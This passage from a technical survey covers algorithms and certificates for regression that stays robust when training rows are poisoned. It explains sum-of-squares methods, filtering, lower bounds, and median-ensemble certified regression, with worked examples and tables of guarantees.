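Knowing the feature distribution also helps reveal deletions. In the 10,000-row example, a defender who knew that the two features should differ in 1% of the rows would notice that about 100 such rows were missing. The defender still could not recover the coefficients, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) would require the same number of changes.

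A small set of trusted rows can supply the missing information. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) compares a clean reference sample with a larger contaminated one. It makes almost no assumptions about the contamination, and reports better coefficient estimates and predictions in contaminated regressions. However, its contaminated sample is a random mixture of clean and bad rows, so the threat is weaker than an attacker who chooses which clean rows to replace.

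The trusted reference sample also has to be large enough to include rows that can be used to tell the candidate solutions apart. If only 1% of the clean rows can distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), a sample of 50 rows has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A sample of about 300 rows has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and one is enough to choose between the two when the responses contain no noise.

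## How far has later theory weakened the assumptions on the data?

Robust regression is possible when the fourth moments of the features are limited, but an exhaustive search for the best-fitting rows takes exponential time. In 2018, Klivans and colleagues gave one of the first polynomial-time algorithms that withstand attacks on both features and responses. Later papers reduced the error, the number of rows needed or the computing time, sometimes by assuming more about the clean data.

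To compare these results, let σ be the root-mean-square error of the best linear function on clean data. Let the prediction gap be the root-mean-square difference between the fit's predictions and that function's. The fit's mean squared error on new clean data is then σ² plus the square of the gap. With σ = 1 and a gap of 0.3, this error is 1.09.

### A proof that does not need a linear relationship

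If a fit has a low loss on most of the received rows, its squared error on the clean data has two parts. One comes from the clean rows that the fit used, and the loss limits it. The other comes from the clean rows missing from the fit because the attacker replaced them or the algorithm dropped them.

Klivans and colleagues bound the second part using Hölder's inequality. If a share ε of the clean rows is missing, they contribute at most √ε times the square root of the average fourth power of the residuals. When 1% of the rows are missing and the average fourth power is 1, the bound is 0.1. The contribution equals this bound if the missing rows all have squared residuals of 10 and all the other residuals are zero.

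Next we bound the fourth powers. Each residual of the fit is a residual of the best linear function plus the difference between the two functions' predictions. That difference is a linear function of the features, so hypercontractivity applies to it. If K is again the largest fourth-moment ratio in any direction, the average fourth power of the difference is at most K times the square of its average square. The average square is at most twice the sum of the two functions' squared errors.

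The missing rows therefore contribute at most a constant times √(Kε) times the fit's squared error, plus a term for the best linear function. If √(Kε) is small enough, moving the fit's error to one side of the inequality bounds it.

This argument depends on the best linear function only through its residuals, so the true relationship can have any shape. If the residuals don't have very heavy tails, the gap is of order σε^(1/4) for a fixed K. At ε = 1%, that is 0.32σ, ignoring constants. If the features also have well-behaved moments up to order k, the exponent of ε rises from 1/4 to 1/2 − 1/k.

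Correlation between features does not weaken the guarantee, because a linear transformation of the features leaves K unchanged. The theorem does require the responses to lie between known limits, and it applies to predictions clipped to the same range. A similar theorem covers polynomial regression.

### Turning the proof into an algorithm

Klivans and colleagues write the search for the best rows as a system of polynomial equations. Each received row i has an unknown weight wᵢ, and the equation wᵢ² = wᵢ forces the weight to be 0 or 1. The weights must sum to (1 − ε)n. The system also contains n imagined clean rows, which must equal the received rows wherever the weight is 1. They seek the weights, imagined rows and coefficients that minimise the average squared residual on the imagined rows. Such problems are NP-hard in general.

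Sum-of-squares proofs get around this by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which shows that it is never negative. Take two independent features that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the direction (v₁, v₂), the second moment is v₁² + v₂² and the fourth moment is v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴. Three times the square of the second moment exceeds the fourth moment by 2v₁⁴ + 2v₂⁴, which is a sum of squares. This proves K is at most 3 in every direction at once. A computer can search for such proofs efficiently if the polynomials have low degree, but some true inequalities have no proof of this kind.

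The algorithm looks for a table of averages rather than a single solution to the equations. The table contains a value for each unknown, for each product of two unknowns, and so on up to a fixed degree. It must satisfy the equations and give every low-degree square a non-negative average. The averages over a real collection of solutions would meet these conditions, but so can some tables that don't correspond to any solutions. Finding the best table is a convex problem solvable in polynomial time.

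Tables that don't come from actual solutions do no harm, because they still satisfy every inequality that has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof. Klivans and colleagues show that the argument about the missing rows has such a proof. Hölder's inequality has a sum-of-squares version for any data, but the limit on the fourth moment depends on the features. The theorem therefore assumes certifiable hypercontractivity, which means that this limit also has a sum-of-squares proof.

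Finally, the algorithm reads the average coefficients from the table and returns them. Squared error is convex, so the error of the average coefficients is at most the average of the errors.

The method needs on the order of d² rows for d features, so that the distribution's fourth-moment certificate also holds for the clean sample. For the 167 features of the Warfarin data, d² is about 28,000. The computation is a bigger obstacle. Even with only 1,000 rows and ten features, the system has about 12,000 unknowns and 72 million products of two unknowns.

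### Which data have certifiable moments?

When Klivans and colleagues published their theorem, researchers could certify the moments of several families of distributions, including Gaussians, strongly log-concave distributions and distributions with independent, bounded features. An analyst whose features belonged to none of these families had no simple way to tell whether the theorem's condition held.

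Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues largely settled this question for light-tailed data in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024). As *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* reports, they proved that the moment bounds of every sub-Gaussian distribution have sum-of-squares proofs. Analysts can therefore assume an ordinary condition on the tails instead of an algebraic condition that few of them could interpret.

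The strength of the certificate still depends on how heavy the tails are relative to the standard deviation in the same direction. A feature that equals 1 in 1% of the rows and 0 elsewhere is bounded, and therefore sub-Gaussian, but its moment ratio is still 100. The 2024 result shows that a computer can verify bounds on such ratios, but it does not make them smaller.

Guarantees for data with heavier tails must still assume certifiability separately. If standard conjectures in computational complexity hold, some distributions have bounded moments but no sum-of-squares proof of reasonable degree for those bounds.

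### Does the noise depend on the features?

*Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020) reduced the error under the same kind of condition on the features. With certifiable fourth moments, its algorithm achieves a gap of order σ√ε, or 0.1σ at ε = 1%, compared with 0.32σ for the earlier algorithm. This result contradicts the March 2018 claim by Klivans and colleagues that their own dependence on ε was optimal. If the noise is independent of the features, the gap falls further to σε^(3/4), or 0.03σ.

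Independence helps limit the damage an attacker can do by removing rows. At the least-squares solution, the average product of feature and residual is zero in every direction. Removing rows can shift this average, and the shift is largest when the removed rows have large products.

Suppose the attacker removes a fraction ε = 1/10,000 of the rows. A limit on the fourth moment allows a feature to be about ten times its usual size in that fraction of the rows, because 10⁴/10,000 = 1. If the noise is also ten times its usual size in those rows, the products of feature and noise are 100 times their usual size, and removing them shifts the average product by 100/10,000 = 0.01, which is √ε. If the noise is independent of the feature, the two are rarely large in the same row. The product then also has a bounded fourth moment, so it can be only about ten times its usual size in that fraction of the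 rows, and the shift is 10/10,000 = 0.001, which is ε^(3/4).

Noise often depends on the features. For example, patients who need high doses may also respond less predictably. If the true relationship is curved, the residuals of the best linear function also vary systematically with the features. Dropping the assumption of a linear relationship therefore generally means accepting the larger error.

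Sum-of-squares proofs cannot directly use the independence of noise and features, because independence is a statement about all possible events rather than a polynomial inequality. Bakshi and Prasad replace it with a weaker condition on moments. For every direction, the r-th moment of the noise times the feature's component in that direction must be at most a constant times the product of their separate r-th moments. Independent noise satisfies this, and so does some dependent noise. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of moments, but the exponent grows with that number.

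Bakshi and Prasad also state lower bounds that match both rates, but the one for independent noise seems too strong. Its example has uniform noise between −σ and σ, and two candidate coefficient vectors that an attacker can make indistinguishable. If their predictions for a row differ by s, a share s/(2σ) of the responses possible under the first are impossible under the second, so the attacker has to replace the rows with those responses. When K is bounded, a gap of g between the candidates makes their predictions differ by at least 0.7g in at least 1/(4K) of the rows. The attacker then has to replace a share of the rows of order g/(Kσ), so the gap can be at most of order Kεσ. For small ε this is less than σε^(3/4), so the stated bound could hold only if K grew as ε shrank. The algorithm's guarantee is unaffected, but the best possible error for independent noise may be smaller than σε^(3/4).

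### Filtering under a Gaussian assumption

Sum-of-squares algorithms are too slow for most data sets, but stronger assumptions allow faster algorithms. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) assumes that the features are Gaussian and the responses are a linear function of the features plus independent Gaussian noise.

For independent features with variance 1, the algorithm starts from the same products of features and response as robust matching pursuit, but uses a filter instead of trimming. If the products vary too much in some direction, far more rows must lie beyond some threshold than the clean distribution would produce. The algorithm discards those rows, most of which are poisoned, and averages the remaining products to get its first estimate of the coefficients.

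The algorithm then repeats the procedure on the residuals, as the robust-gradient method for sparse regression does, so that the error no longer depends on the size of the true coefficients.

If every round uses the same rows, the current coefficients depend on the data and may happen to point towards one row. In d dimensions, that row's squared product in the same direction can be of order d², and averaging it out would take about d² rows. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that only rows with large residuals cause this problem. Their algorithm sets these rows aside during each round and puts them back at the end, because many may be clean. This reduces the requirement to about d/ε² rows, and the gap is of order σε·log(1/ε), close to the limit of order σε for any method.

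If the covariance is unknown, the algorithm first estimates it robustly and then transforms the features to make them nearly independent. This step needs another d²/ε² rows, but these do not need responses. For 167 features and ε = 1%, d/ε² is about 1.7 million rows and d²/ε² is about 280 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Robust gradients and the condition number

Two other methods from 2018, SEVER and a robust form of gradient descent by Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, assume a linear relationship but not Gaussian features. SEVER removes rows with unusual gradients. Both methods need only bounded fourth moments, and the bound doesn't need a sum-of-squares certificate.

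In exchange, their error depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. According to Bakshi and Prasad, the excess squared error of both methods is of order εκ²σ², so the gap is of order σκ√ε. The original analyses also required many rows. *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) gives the requirement as order d⁵ for SEVER and d² for the method of Prasad and colleagues, and introduces an algorithm that needs only about d/ε.

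*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) explains where κ comes from. The true gradient is the covariance matrix times the difference between the current and true coefficients. The robust average of the gradients has an error of about √ε times the length of that difference. If the covariance matrix has a largest eigenvalue of 1, the true gradient can be as little as 1/κ times as long as the difference, so the relative error can reach κ√ε. If the relative error is too large, the steps may not lead towards the solution, so the method needs ε to be below about 1/κ².

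The condition number depends partly on units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million. Standardising each feature removes this dependence, but correlations remain. The earlier example with three correlated features has a κ of about 12 even though all the variances are 1. Ignoring constants, the limit of 1/κ² is only 0.7%.

*Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) improved this limit to about 1/κ, or 8% in the example, by measuring errors in predictions instead of coefficients. The gap also fell to order σ√(εκ), but the number of rows needed rose to about d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴. The algorithm alternates between fitting the coefficients and removing outliers.

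Adil and colleagues analysed the same algorithm for Gaussian features and reduced the number of rows it needs to about d/ε⁴. The proof must show that, after discarding a few rows, certain fourth-order averages stay bounded in every direction. It checks a grid of directions whose number grows exponentially with d, so the probability of failure in each direction must be exponentially small in d. The earlier proof bounded this probability by about exp(−n/d), which requires d² rows. For Gaussian features, the component in one direction is independent of the perpendicular components. Adil and colleagues used this to lower the bound to close to exp(−n), for which roughly d rows suffice.

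The improvement is clearest when there are many features. With 1,000 features and ε = 10%, the formula's row count falls from about a billion to ten million, ignoring constants. At ε = 1%, the newer formula still gives 100 billion rows.

The table compares the guarantees, omitting constants and factors logarithmic in the number of rows. The first three guarantees assume a linear relationship with independent noise.

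| Clean data | Source | Prediction gap | Gap at ε = 1% | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features, known covariance | Diakonikolas and colleagues | σε·log(1/ε) | 0.05σ | d/ε² |
| Gaussian features, unknown covariance | Diakonikolas and colleagues | σε·log(1/ε) | 0.05σ | d²/ε² |
| Gaussian features, κ below about 1/ε | Adil and colleagues | σ√(εκ) | 0.35σ if κ = 12 | d/ε⁴ |
| Certifiable fourth moments, independent noise | Bakshi and Prasad | σε^(3/4) | 0.03σ | polynomial in d |
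| Certifiable fourth moments, any noise | Bakshi and Prasad | σ√ε | 0.10σ | polynomial in d |
| Certifiable fourth moments, any noise | Klivans and colleagues | σε^(1/4) | 0.32σ | polynomial in d |

Adil and colleagues list σ√ε for the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues in their comparison table. With fourth moments, √ε is the rate for the excess squared error, and the gap is its square root. The Gaussian rate of ε·log(1/ε) is the best as ε approaches zero, but ignoring constants, it is lower than ε^(3/4) only when ε is less than about 0.02%.

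### Sparse regression with correlated, heavy-tailed features

The guarantees for the robust-gradient method for sparse regression required Gaussian features and, when the covariance matrix was unknown, required that matrix to have few non-zero entries. In *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, Liu and Novikov remove both restrictions. They assume a constant bound on the condition number, a bounded third moment in every direction, and a bounded fourth moment for each feature. With k relevant features out of p, their polynomial-time algorithm achieves a gap of order σ√ε from about k²·log p/ε rows.

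The condition on the noise is also very weak. An adversary may choose all the noise, as long as they choose it without seeing the features and at least 1% of the noise values lie between −σ and σ. This allows Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Remove extremely large feature values.
2. Filter out rows that make the features vary too much in some sparse direction.
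3. Minimise Huber's loss on the remaining rows, plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients.

The first step breaks the linear relationship in any row where it changes a relevant feature. But only k features are relevant, and the threshold is high enough that each exceeds it with probability at most ε/(2k). The step therefore breaks the relationship in at most about an ε/2 fraction of the rows, which the proof treats as extra corrupted rows.

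The last step is a convex method, and Chen, Caramanis and Mannor proved in 2013 that a single poisoned row can make methods of this kind fail. It works here because the data are filtered first. Huber's loss limits how much a response can affect the coefficients, so a row can have a large effect only through its features. After filtering, the remaining poisoned rows cannot have large features in any one sparse direction, so their total effect is at most of order √ε. Pensia, Jog and Loh had introduced this combination of filtering and Huber's loss for non-sparse regression.

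Liu and Novikov reduce the gap to σε^(3/4) by using more rows and filtering with fourth moments instead of second moments. This filtering requires a sum-of-squares certificate and bounded eighth moments for the individual features. The 2024 result on certifiability extends the guarantee to all sub-Gaussian features, as long as the condition number is bounded.

This requires about k⁴·log p/ε³ rows. In the gene example with ε = 10%, the number of rows rises from about 9,900 to 99 million, ignoring constants, while the gap falls only from 0.32σ to 0.18σ. Liu and Novikov give evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid this growth in k. For algorithms that access the data only through estimated averages, the lower bound is about k² rows when the features are independent Gaussians, and about k⁴ when the covariance is unknown and the gap must be well below √ε.

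### Attacks on the responses alone

If the features are trustworthy, a guarantee may need no assumption about their distribution. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, proved such a guarantee for regression where the rows arrive one at a time, even if an adversary chooses each row's features in response to what has happened so far.

Chen, Koehler and colleagues still assume that the attacker cannot choose which responses to corrupt. Under their model, Huber contamination, these responses are selected at random, so at a contamination level of 10% the attacker can corrupt only about a tenth of the rows that carry information about the slope. If only 1% of the rows carried that information, an attacker who could choose would corrupt all of them.

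The algorithm of Chen, Koehler and colleagues alternates between ordinary least squares and a convex program that finds the best weights for the rows, subject to a condition on eigenvalues. Such a condition can prevent the algorithm from discarding all the rows that carry information about some direction, which is how simple trimming fails. The method tolerates as much contamination as any method can. By contrast, Chen, Koehler and colleagues proved strong lower bounds against Huber's method and every other estimator that minimises a convex loss of the residuals. Huber's loss therefore does well when the features satisfy a moment condition, but not when they can be arbitrary.

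### Rows that depend on one another

Most of these guarantees assume that the clean rows are independent, which is false for time series. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) studies a system in which today's n measurements predict tomorrow's through an unknown matrix. One corrupted day then spoils two rows, because its measurements are the responses in one and the features in the next.

One method represents the damage to each row as an extra unknown vector and adds a penalty that favours solutions in which most of these vectors are zero. A preliminary filter removes pairs of days with very large values. The theorem assumes that the effects of a shock die out over time and that the random shocks are Gaussian. The attacker must choose which days to corrupt without looking at the data, but can then enter any values.

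As the series gets longer, the bound on the error of the whole matrix approaches order √(nε), ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of measurements. For n = 10 and ε = 1%, √(nε) is about 0.32. The bound grows with n, and Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi do not think this rate is optimal for estimating the matrix alone.

### What fast algorithms probably cannot do

For Gaussian features with an unknown covariance, an exponential-time method can reach a gap of order σε with about d/ε² rows. Polynomial-time algorithms that get close to this error need on the order of d² rows or more when ε is a constant. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that polynomial-time algorithms cannot avoid needing this many rows. An algorithm that works only with estimated averages cannot achieve a gap well below √ε on all such problems unless it uses exponentially many averages, or averages so precise that each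 takes about d² rows to estimate. They note that the robust high-dimensional algorithms known at the time all work only with estimated averages.

In the proof, the attacker hides the one direction that predicts the response. Suppose the clean features have variance 2/3 in that direction and variance 1 in all others, and the attacker controls 10% of the rows. If the poisoned rows have variance 4 in the hidden direction, the overall variance there is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, the same as everywhere else. By choosing the poisoned rows more carefully, the attacker can match the first three moments of a standard Gaussian for every value of the response. The algorithm then has to use fourth moments, and there are so many that it needs about d² rows to find the hidden direction.

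This matching is possible only if the true coefficients are small, of order √ε. The lower bound therefore allows a fast algorithm with d rows and a gap of order √ε when κ is bounded, and such algorithms exist.

Adil and colleagues extended the argument to larger condition numbers. As long as εκ is below some constant, the same kind of algorithm needs about d² rows to achieve a gap well below √(εκ), so their algorithm is probably close to the best possible with few rows. However, the bound on the number of rows also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in 1/ε. If the constant in the exponent is 1, this factor is about 1/22,000 at ε = 10%, and the bound exceeds d only with more than about 22,000 features.

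The same paper also constructs an attack for larger εκ, in which the poisoned rows completely hide a linear relationship from any test that uses only the first three moments. The attack requires εκ to be at least 1 − ε, because otherwise the poisoned rows would need negative variance in some direction. For κ = 12, it becomes possible at a corruption fraction of about 8%. This agrees with the limit of 1/κ in the algorithm's guarantee, which suggests that the limit reflects a real difficulty and not just a weakness of the proof.

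Above this threshold, algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data need at least about dε²κ² or ε²d² rows, whichever is smaller, to do much better than always predicting zero. With 10,000 features, ε = 10% and κ = 50, that is about 250,000 rows. Both kinds of lower bound cover only a class of algorithms, although a broad one, so they are evidence that the problem is hard, not proof. Adil and colleagues also know of no efficient algorithm that succeeds with only dε²κ² rows. Known methods that avoid the limit on εκ estimate the covariance first. Of these, the one that needs the fewest rows, from 2025, needs slightly more than ε²d² or d, whichever is larger.

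## How can a single prediction be certified with no assumption on data or model?

Recovery guarantees hold only if the clean data meets conditions that a defender cannot confirm from poisoned rows. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid such conditions by certifying one prediction at a time, for any type of model.

Their method exploits the median's breakdown point of 50%. The median of the responses would ignore the features, so they take the median of many models' predictions:

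1. Split the training rows into an odd number T of parts, using a rule that depends only on the row itself.
2. Train one submodel on each part.
3. For a new feature vector, predict the median of the T submodels' predictions.

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this partitioned certified regression. Each row belongs to one part, so an attacker who inserts or deletes a row can change only one submodel.

### Why the median gives a certificate

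Suppose the prediction must not exceed an upper limit. Since T is odd, the median is within the limit exactly when at least (T + 1)/2 of the predictions are. Let m be the number of submodels that currently predict a value within the limit.

After c insertions and deletions, at least T − c submodels still have the same training rows as before, so they make the same predictions. The attacker has moved at most c predictions, which leaves at least m − c within the limit. The median therefore stays within the limit as long as m − c is at least (T + 1)/2, and the certified robustness is

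R = m − (T + 1)/2.

The same argument works for a lower limit. An attacker needs to break only one of the two limits, so R for both together is the smaller of their two R values.

For example, suppose 80 of 101 submodels predict a value below the upper limit and 90 predict a value above the lower limit. Half the ensemble, rounded up, is 51. The upper limit can withstand 80 − 51 = 29 changes and the lower limit 90 − 51 = 39. R is the smaller of the two, 29.

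The proof assumes that an attacker can use a single training row to make a submodel predict anything. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption. It is pessimistic, but it means the defender does not have to know how the submodels work or where the rows came from.

R can never exceed (T − 1)/2, even if all the submodels agree. To certify a prediction against 100 changes to a training set of 10,000 rows, or 1%, the defender needs at least 201 submodels, each trained on about 50 rows. Certifying against more changes therefore leaves less data for each submodel.

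### Votes and numbers

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) had already certified classifiers in this way. Its submodels vote for a label, the label with the most votes wins, and the certificate depends on that label's lead over the runner-up. The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs.

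Hammoudeh and Lowd observed that a majority vote between two labels is a median. If the votes are −1 and +1 and their number is odd, the median vote is the majority label. Conversely, numerical predictions can be turned into votes by comparing each one with a limit and counting it as "within" or "beyond". In a 2023 talk, they gave the example of five predictions, 2.2, 3.1, 4.2, 5.0 and 6.1, with an upper limit between the last two. The vote is four to one for "within", so an attacker can change one vote without changing the majority, and R = 1.

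The numbers and the votes provably always have the same R, so a method that certifies a vote between two labels can also certify a regression. Computer scientists call this a reduction because it solves one problem by converting it into another.

Using the median instead of the mean loses little accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two on unpoisoned data in 20 settings. The median was more accurate in 11, the mean in five, and they tied in four.

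Since a replacement counts as two changes, an R of 29 covers 14 replacements. If the attacker can alter only labels, Levine and Feizi avoid this doubling by assigning rows to parts without using the label, so an altered row stays in its part and affects only one submodel. The same method should work for regression with trusted features, so an R of 29 would cover 29 altered responses.

### The nearest-neighbour version

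The simplest certified regressor uses no submodels. It predicts the median response of the k training rows whose features are most similar to the new feature vector. If k is fixed and odd, an inserted row replaces at most one neighbour, and a deleted neighbour is replaced by the next nearest row. Each change swaps at most one response, so R is again the number of responses within the limit minus ⌈k/2⌉.

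Another version uses every row within a fixed distance as a neighbour, so an inserted row no longer pushes one out. Suppose there are five neighbours with responses 2.2, 3.1, 4.2, 5.0 and 6.1, and the upper limit is 5.5. Two insertions with huge responses raise the median to 5.0, which is within the limit, and a third raises it to 5.55, which is over. R is therefore 2, compared with 1 when k is fixed at five. In general, if m of the T neighbours have responses within the limit, Hammoudeh and Lowd certify 2m − T − 1 changes, about twice as many as with a fixed k.

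### Submodels that can withstand a change

It is often too pessimistic to assume that one change to the training data is enough to push a submodel's prediction past the limit. If the prediction is far from the limit, the attacker may need two or more changes. The weighted version of the ensemble therefore uses, for each submodel, the smallest number of changes that could push its prediction past the limit.

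In the example with 101 submodels, the attacker can move the median past the upper limit only by pushing 30 of the 80 submodels over it. If each takes two changes, the attacker needs 60, so the upper limit holds against up to 59 changes instead of 29. If 20 of the 80 take only one change, the attacker can push those 20 and ten of the others with 40 changes, so the limit holds against up to 39.

The hard part is proving that it takes more than one change to push a submodel's prediction over the limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd retrain each submodel once for each of its rows, leaving that row out. If all these predictions stay within the limit, no single deletion can push the submodel over it. With 10,000 rows in 101 parts, the defender has to train 10,101 models. Proving that it takes at least three changes would also require leaving out every pair of rows within a part, which adds about 490,000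 models.

Retraining gives no guarantee against insertions, because the defender cannot try every row an attacker might insert. The weighted results therefore cover an attacker who only deletes rows. This restriction matters most for linear submodels, because one inserted row with extreme features can change a ridge regression almost arbitrarily, while deleting one of 200 rows usually changes it very little.

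Using nearest-neighbour submodels could raise the number of row changes, including insertions, needed to corrupt each submodel. But Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that such an ensemble has only about half the certified robustness of one nearest-neighbour model trained on all the rows, because the attacker can target just over half of the submodels, which are trained on about half of the data.

### Submodels that share rows

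Splitting the data into separate parts leaves each submodel with few rows. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced a classifier whose submodels share data, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted it to regression. They divide the rows into small blocks and give each block to d submodels. One changed row can affect d submodels, but the ensemble has d times as many submodels as a split into separate parts with the same number of rows per submodel.

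These two effects would roughly cancel out if the attacker could always find blocks that affect d new submodels within the limit. But some of the submodels that use a block may already be beyond the limit, and others may use a block that the attacker has already changed, so the attacker needs more changes than with separate parts.

Finding the smallest attack is NP-hard. A fast greedy method, which repeatedly picks the block that affects the most remaining submodels, finds a small attack, but not necessarily the smallest. To get a certificate, the defender has to divide the size of the greedy attack by the largest factor by which it could exceed the smallest. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this usually cancels the gain from sharing rows among submodels.

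They use an integer program instead, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. One variable for each block records how many changes the attacker makes there. A yes-or-no variable for each submodel records whether the attacker has pushed it over the limit, which requires at least a given number of changes across that submodel's blocks. The program finds the fewest total changes that push enough submodels over. Even if the solver runs out of time, it can return a proven lower bound on this minimum, so the defender still gets a valid certificate. With a time limit of 20 minutes, most runs either finished almost at once or used the full 20 minutes.

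The printed program for the unweighted version contains an error that can make R too high by one. Suppose all five submodels are within the limit and three share a block. Inserting one row into that block can push those three submodels, and therefore the median, over the limit, so R should be 0. But the program calculates how many changes it takes to push 5 − 3 = 2 submodels over, and returns 1. It should calculate the number of changes for three submodels and then subtract one, as the weighted program does. Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that the weighted figure was sometimes one lower, but thought this was because the weighted program was slightly too cautious.

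### The tests on six data sets

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on five regression data sets and on Spambase, a set of emails labelled as spam or not. For the ensembles, they tried ridge regression and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and reported whichever did better on held-out data. XGBoost did better on three of the five regression sets, so a defence restricted to linear models would have lost accuracy on those three.

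The experiments measure certified accuracy, the share of test predictions whose R is at least a given number. The limits lie around each true answer, so a prediction has to be both accurate and stable to count. The table compares one ordinary model trained on all the rows with the weighted overlapping ensemble at R = 1, using the smallest submodels tested.

| Data set | Training rows | Allowed error | Submodel | Accuracy of one model | Rows per submodel | Certified accuracy at R = 1 |
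|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames house prices | 2,600 | 15% | XGBoost | 90% | 10 | 66% |
| Austin house prices | 12,000 | 15% | XGBoost | 71% | 17 | 44% |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 15% | Ridge | 74% | 48 | 75% |
| Temperature | 308,000 | 3 °C | Ridge | 86% | 103 | 85% |
| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 3 years | XGBoost | 93% | 13 | 66% |
| Spambase | 4,100 | None | Ridge | 88% | 14 | 86% |

Splitting the data lowered the peak certified accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The drop was largest on the housing and life-expectancy data, where each submodel trained on fewer than 20 rows with more than 200 features. Accuracy barely fell on the diamond and temperature data, because a small share of each dataset was enough to train a good ridge regression.

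In the best-known result, the weighted overlapping ensemble certified about half of the predictions on the Ames and life-expectancy data at 1% corruption, or about 26 changes. This figure covers only deletions. The simple partitioned ensemble, which also covers insertions, did nearly as well, certifying 52% of Ames predictions against 20 changes and 47% of life-expectancy predictions against 30. On the Austin data, the weighted overlapping ensemble certified only 19% of predictions at 1% corruption, which is about 120 changes.

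On the temperature data, most of the robustness depended on the attacker being unable to insert rows. With 1,501 separate parts, the partitioned ensemble cannot certify any prediction against more than 750 changes. The weighted version certified 57% of predictions against 1,000 deletions.

Letting submodels share rows helped most when the attacker had to push many submodels over the limit. On the Ames data, with each submodel trained on 1/25 of the rows, the weighted ensemble certified 24% of predictions against 12 deletions when it used 25 submodels trained on separate parts, and 49% when it used 425 submodels trained on overlapping parts.

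Computing the weights was slow. With 51 parts, training the partitioned ensemble on the temperature data took 2.4 seconds on one processor core, while the weighted version took more than four hours.

The nearest-neighbour method certified fewer predictions than the ensembles at low levels of corruption, but withstood far more changes. On the Ames data, it certified 30% of predictions at 4% corruption. This is partly because Hammoudeh and Lowd set k to about half the number of training rows. A model that averages over so many different houses, or days, can end up predicting nearly the same value for everything.

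On the temperature data, the method certified 24% of predictions against one change and 21% against 2,400. If the temperatures were Gaussian with the same standard deviation of 10.3 °C, always predicting the mean would be right to within 3 °C about 23% of the time. No attacker could change that constant prediction, but it would be of little use. The pattern is the same on Spambase, where the method certified 64% of its answers against one change and always answering "not spam" would be right about 61% of the time.

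### What the certificate still requires

The certificate makes no assumption about the data distribution or the type of model, but the defender's procedure has to meet some conditions. One is that the rule that assigns each row to a part must depend only on that row. If the defender instead assigned rows to parts in turn, an attacker who inserted one row at the top would move every later row into the next part, and could change all the submodels at once.

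Levine and Feizi use a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each row into a whole number. They divide that number by the number of parts, and the remainder determines which part the row goes to. For images, the hash function adds up the pixel values. The rule does not have to be secret, because the proof already allows the attacker to choose which submodel each inserted row goes to.

Training must also be deterministic, so that the same rows always produce the same submodel. Neural networks usually start from random weights and train on the rows in a random order, so Levine and Feizi sort the rows within each part and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the submodels' errors less alike and the ensemble more accurate.

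Submodels must not share anything that an attacker can influence. Analysts often standardise features using the mean and standard deviation of all the rows, but a single extreme row would then change the inputs of every submodel. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore left the features unstandardised for their ensembles. For the nearest-neighbour method, they scaled each feature to between 0 and 1, which they acknowledge limits inserted rows to each feature's original range. Model settings such as the strength of a penalty raise the same problem if the defender chooses them using poisoned rows. The defender could instead choose them using a small trusted data set, or separately within each part.

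The tests set the limits around the true answer, which is unknown when the model is in use. Sometimes the application supplies limits, such as a patient's safe dose range. Otherwise, the defender can choose a budget and work out the limits from the submodels' predictions. With 101 submodels and a budget of 29 changes, an attacker can move the median from the 51st smallest prediction no further than the 22nd or the 80th. The median is therefore certified to stay between those two values, whatever the true answer is. The defender can choose limits after seeing the predictions, because the proof holds for all limits at once and involves no probabilities.

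### Stable predictions can be wrong

A guarantee of stability can be useful even without a guarantee of accuracy. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) recommends a stability guarantee for decisions about loans or parole, where people need to know that nobody tampered with the data to force a particular outcome.

Splitting the data can itself make a submodel's prediction wrong. For example, a clean dataset might have 9,900 rows with x = 0 and y = 0, and 100 rows with x = 1 and y = 1. The right prediction at x = 1 is 1. If the data is split into 101 parts, about 64 contain at least one row with x = 1, and their submodels predict about 1. The other submodels fit a slope of zero and predict 0. The median is still right, and for limits of 0.5 and 1.5, R is about 64 − 51 = 13.

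With 201 parts, only about 79 contain an informative row. The other 122 submodels predict 0, so the median is 0, which is wrong even without an attack. For limits of −0.5 and 0.5, this wrong prediction has an R of about 122 − 101 = 21, making it more robust than the right prediction was with 101 parts.

This example also shows why a certificate does not need the moment conditions that recovery guarantees require. If too few rows carry information about the slope, a recovery guarantee can fail without the defender noticing. Here, either R is small or the prediction is stable but wrong, and the certificate holds in both cases because it does not guarantee that the slope is correct.

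### Data that are already poisoned

A certificate computed from poisoned data also covers the clean data if the attacker made at most R changes, because one deletion undoes an insertion and one insertion undoes a deletion.

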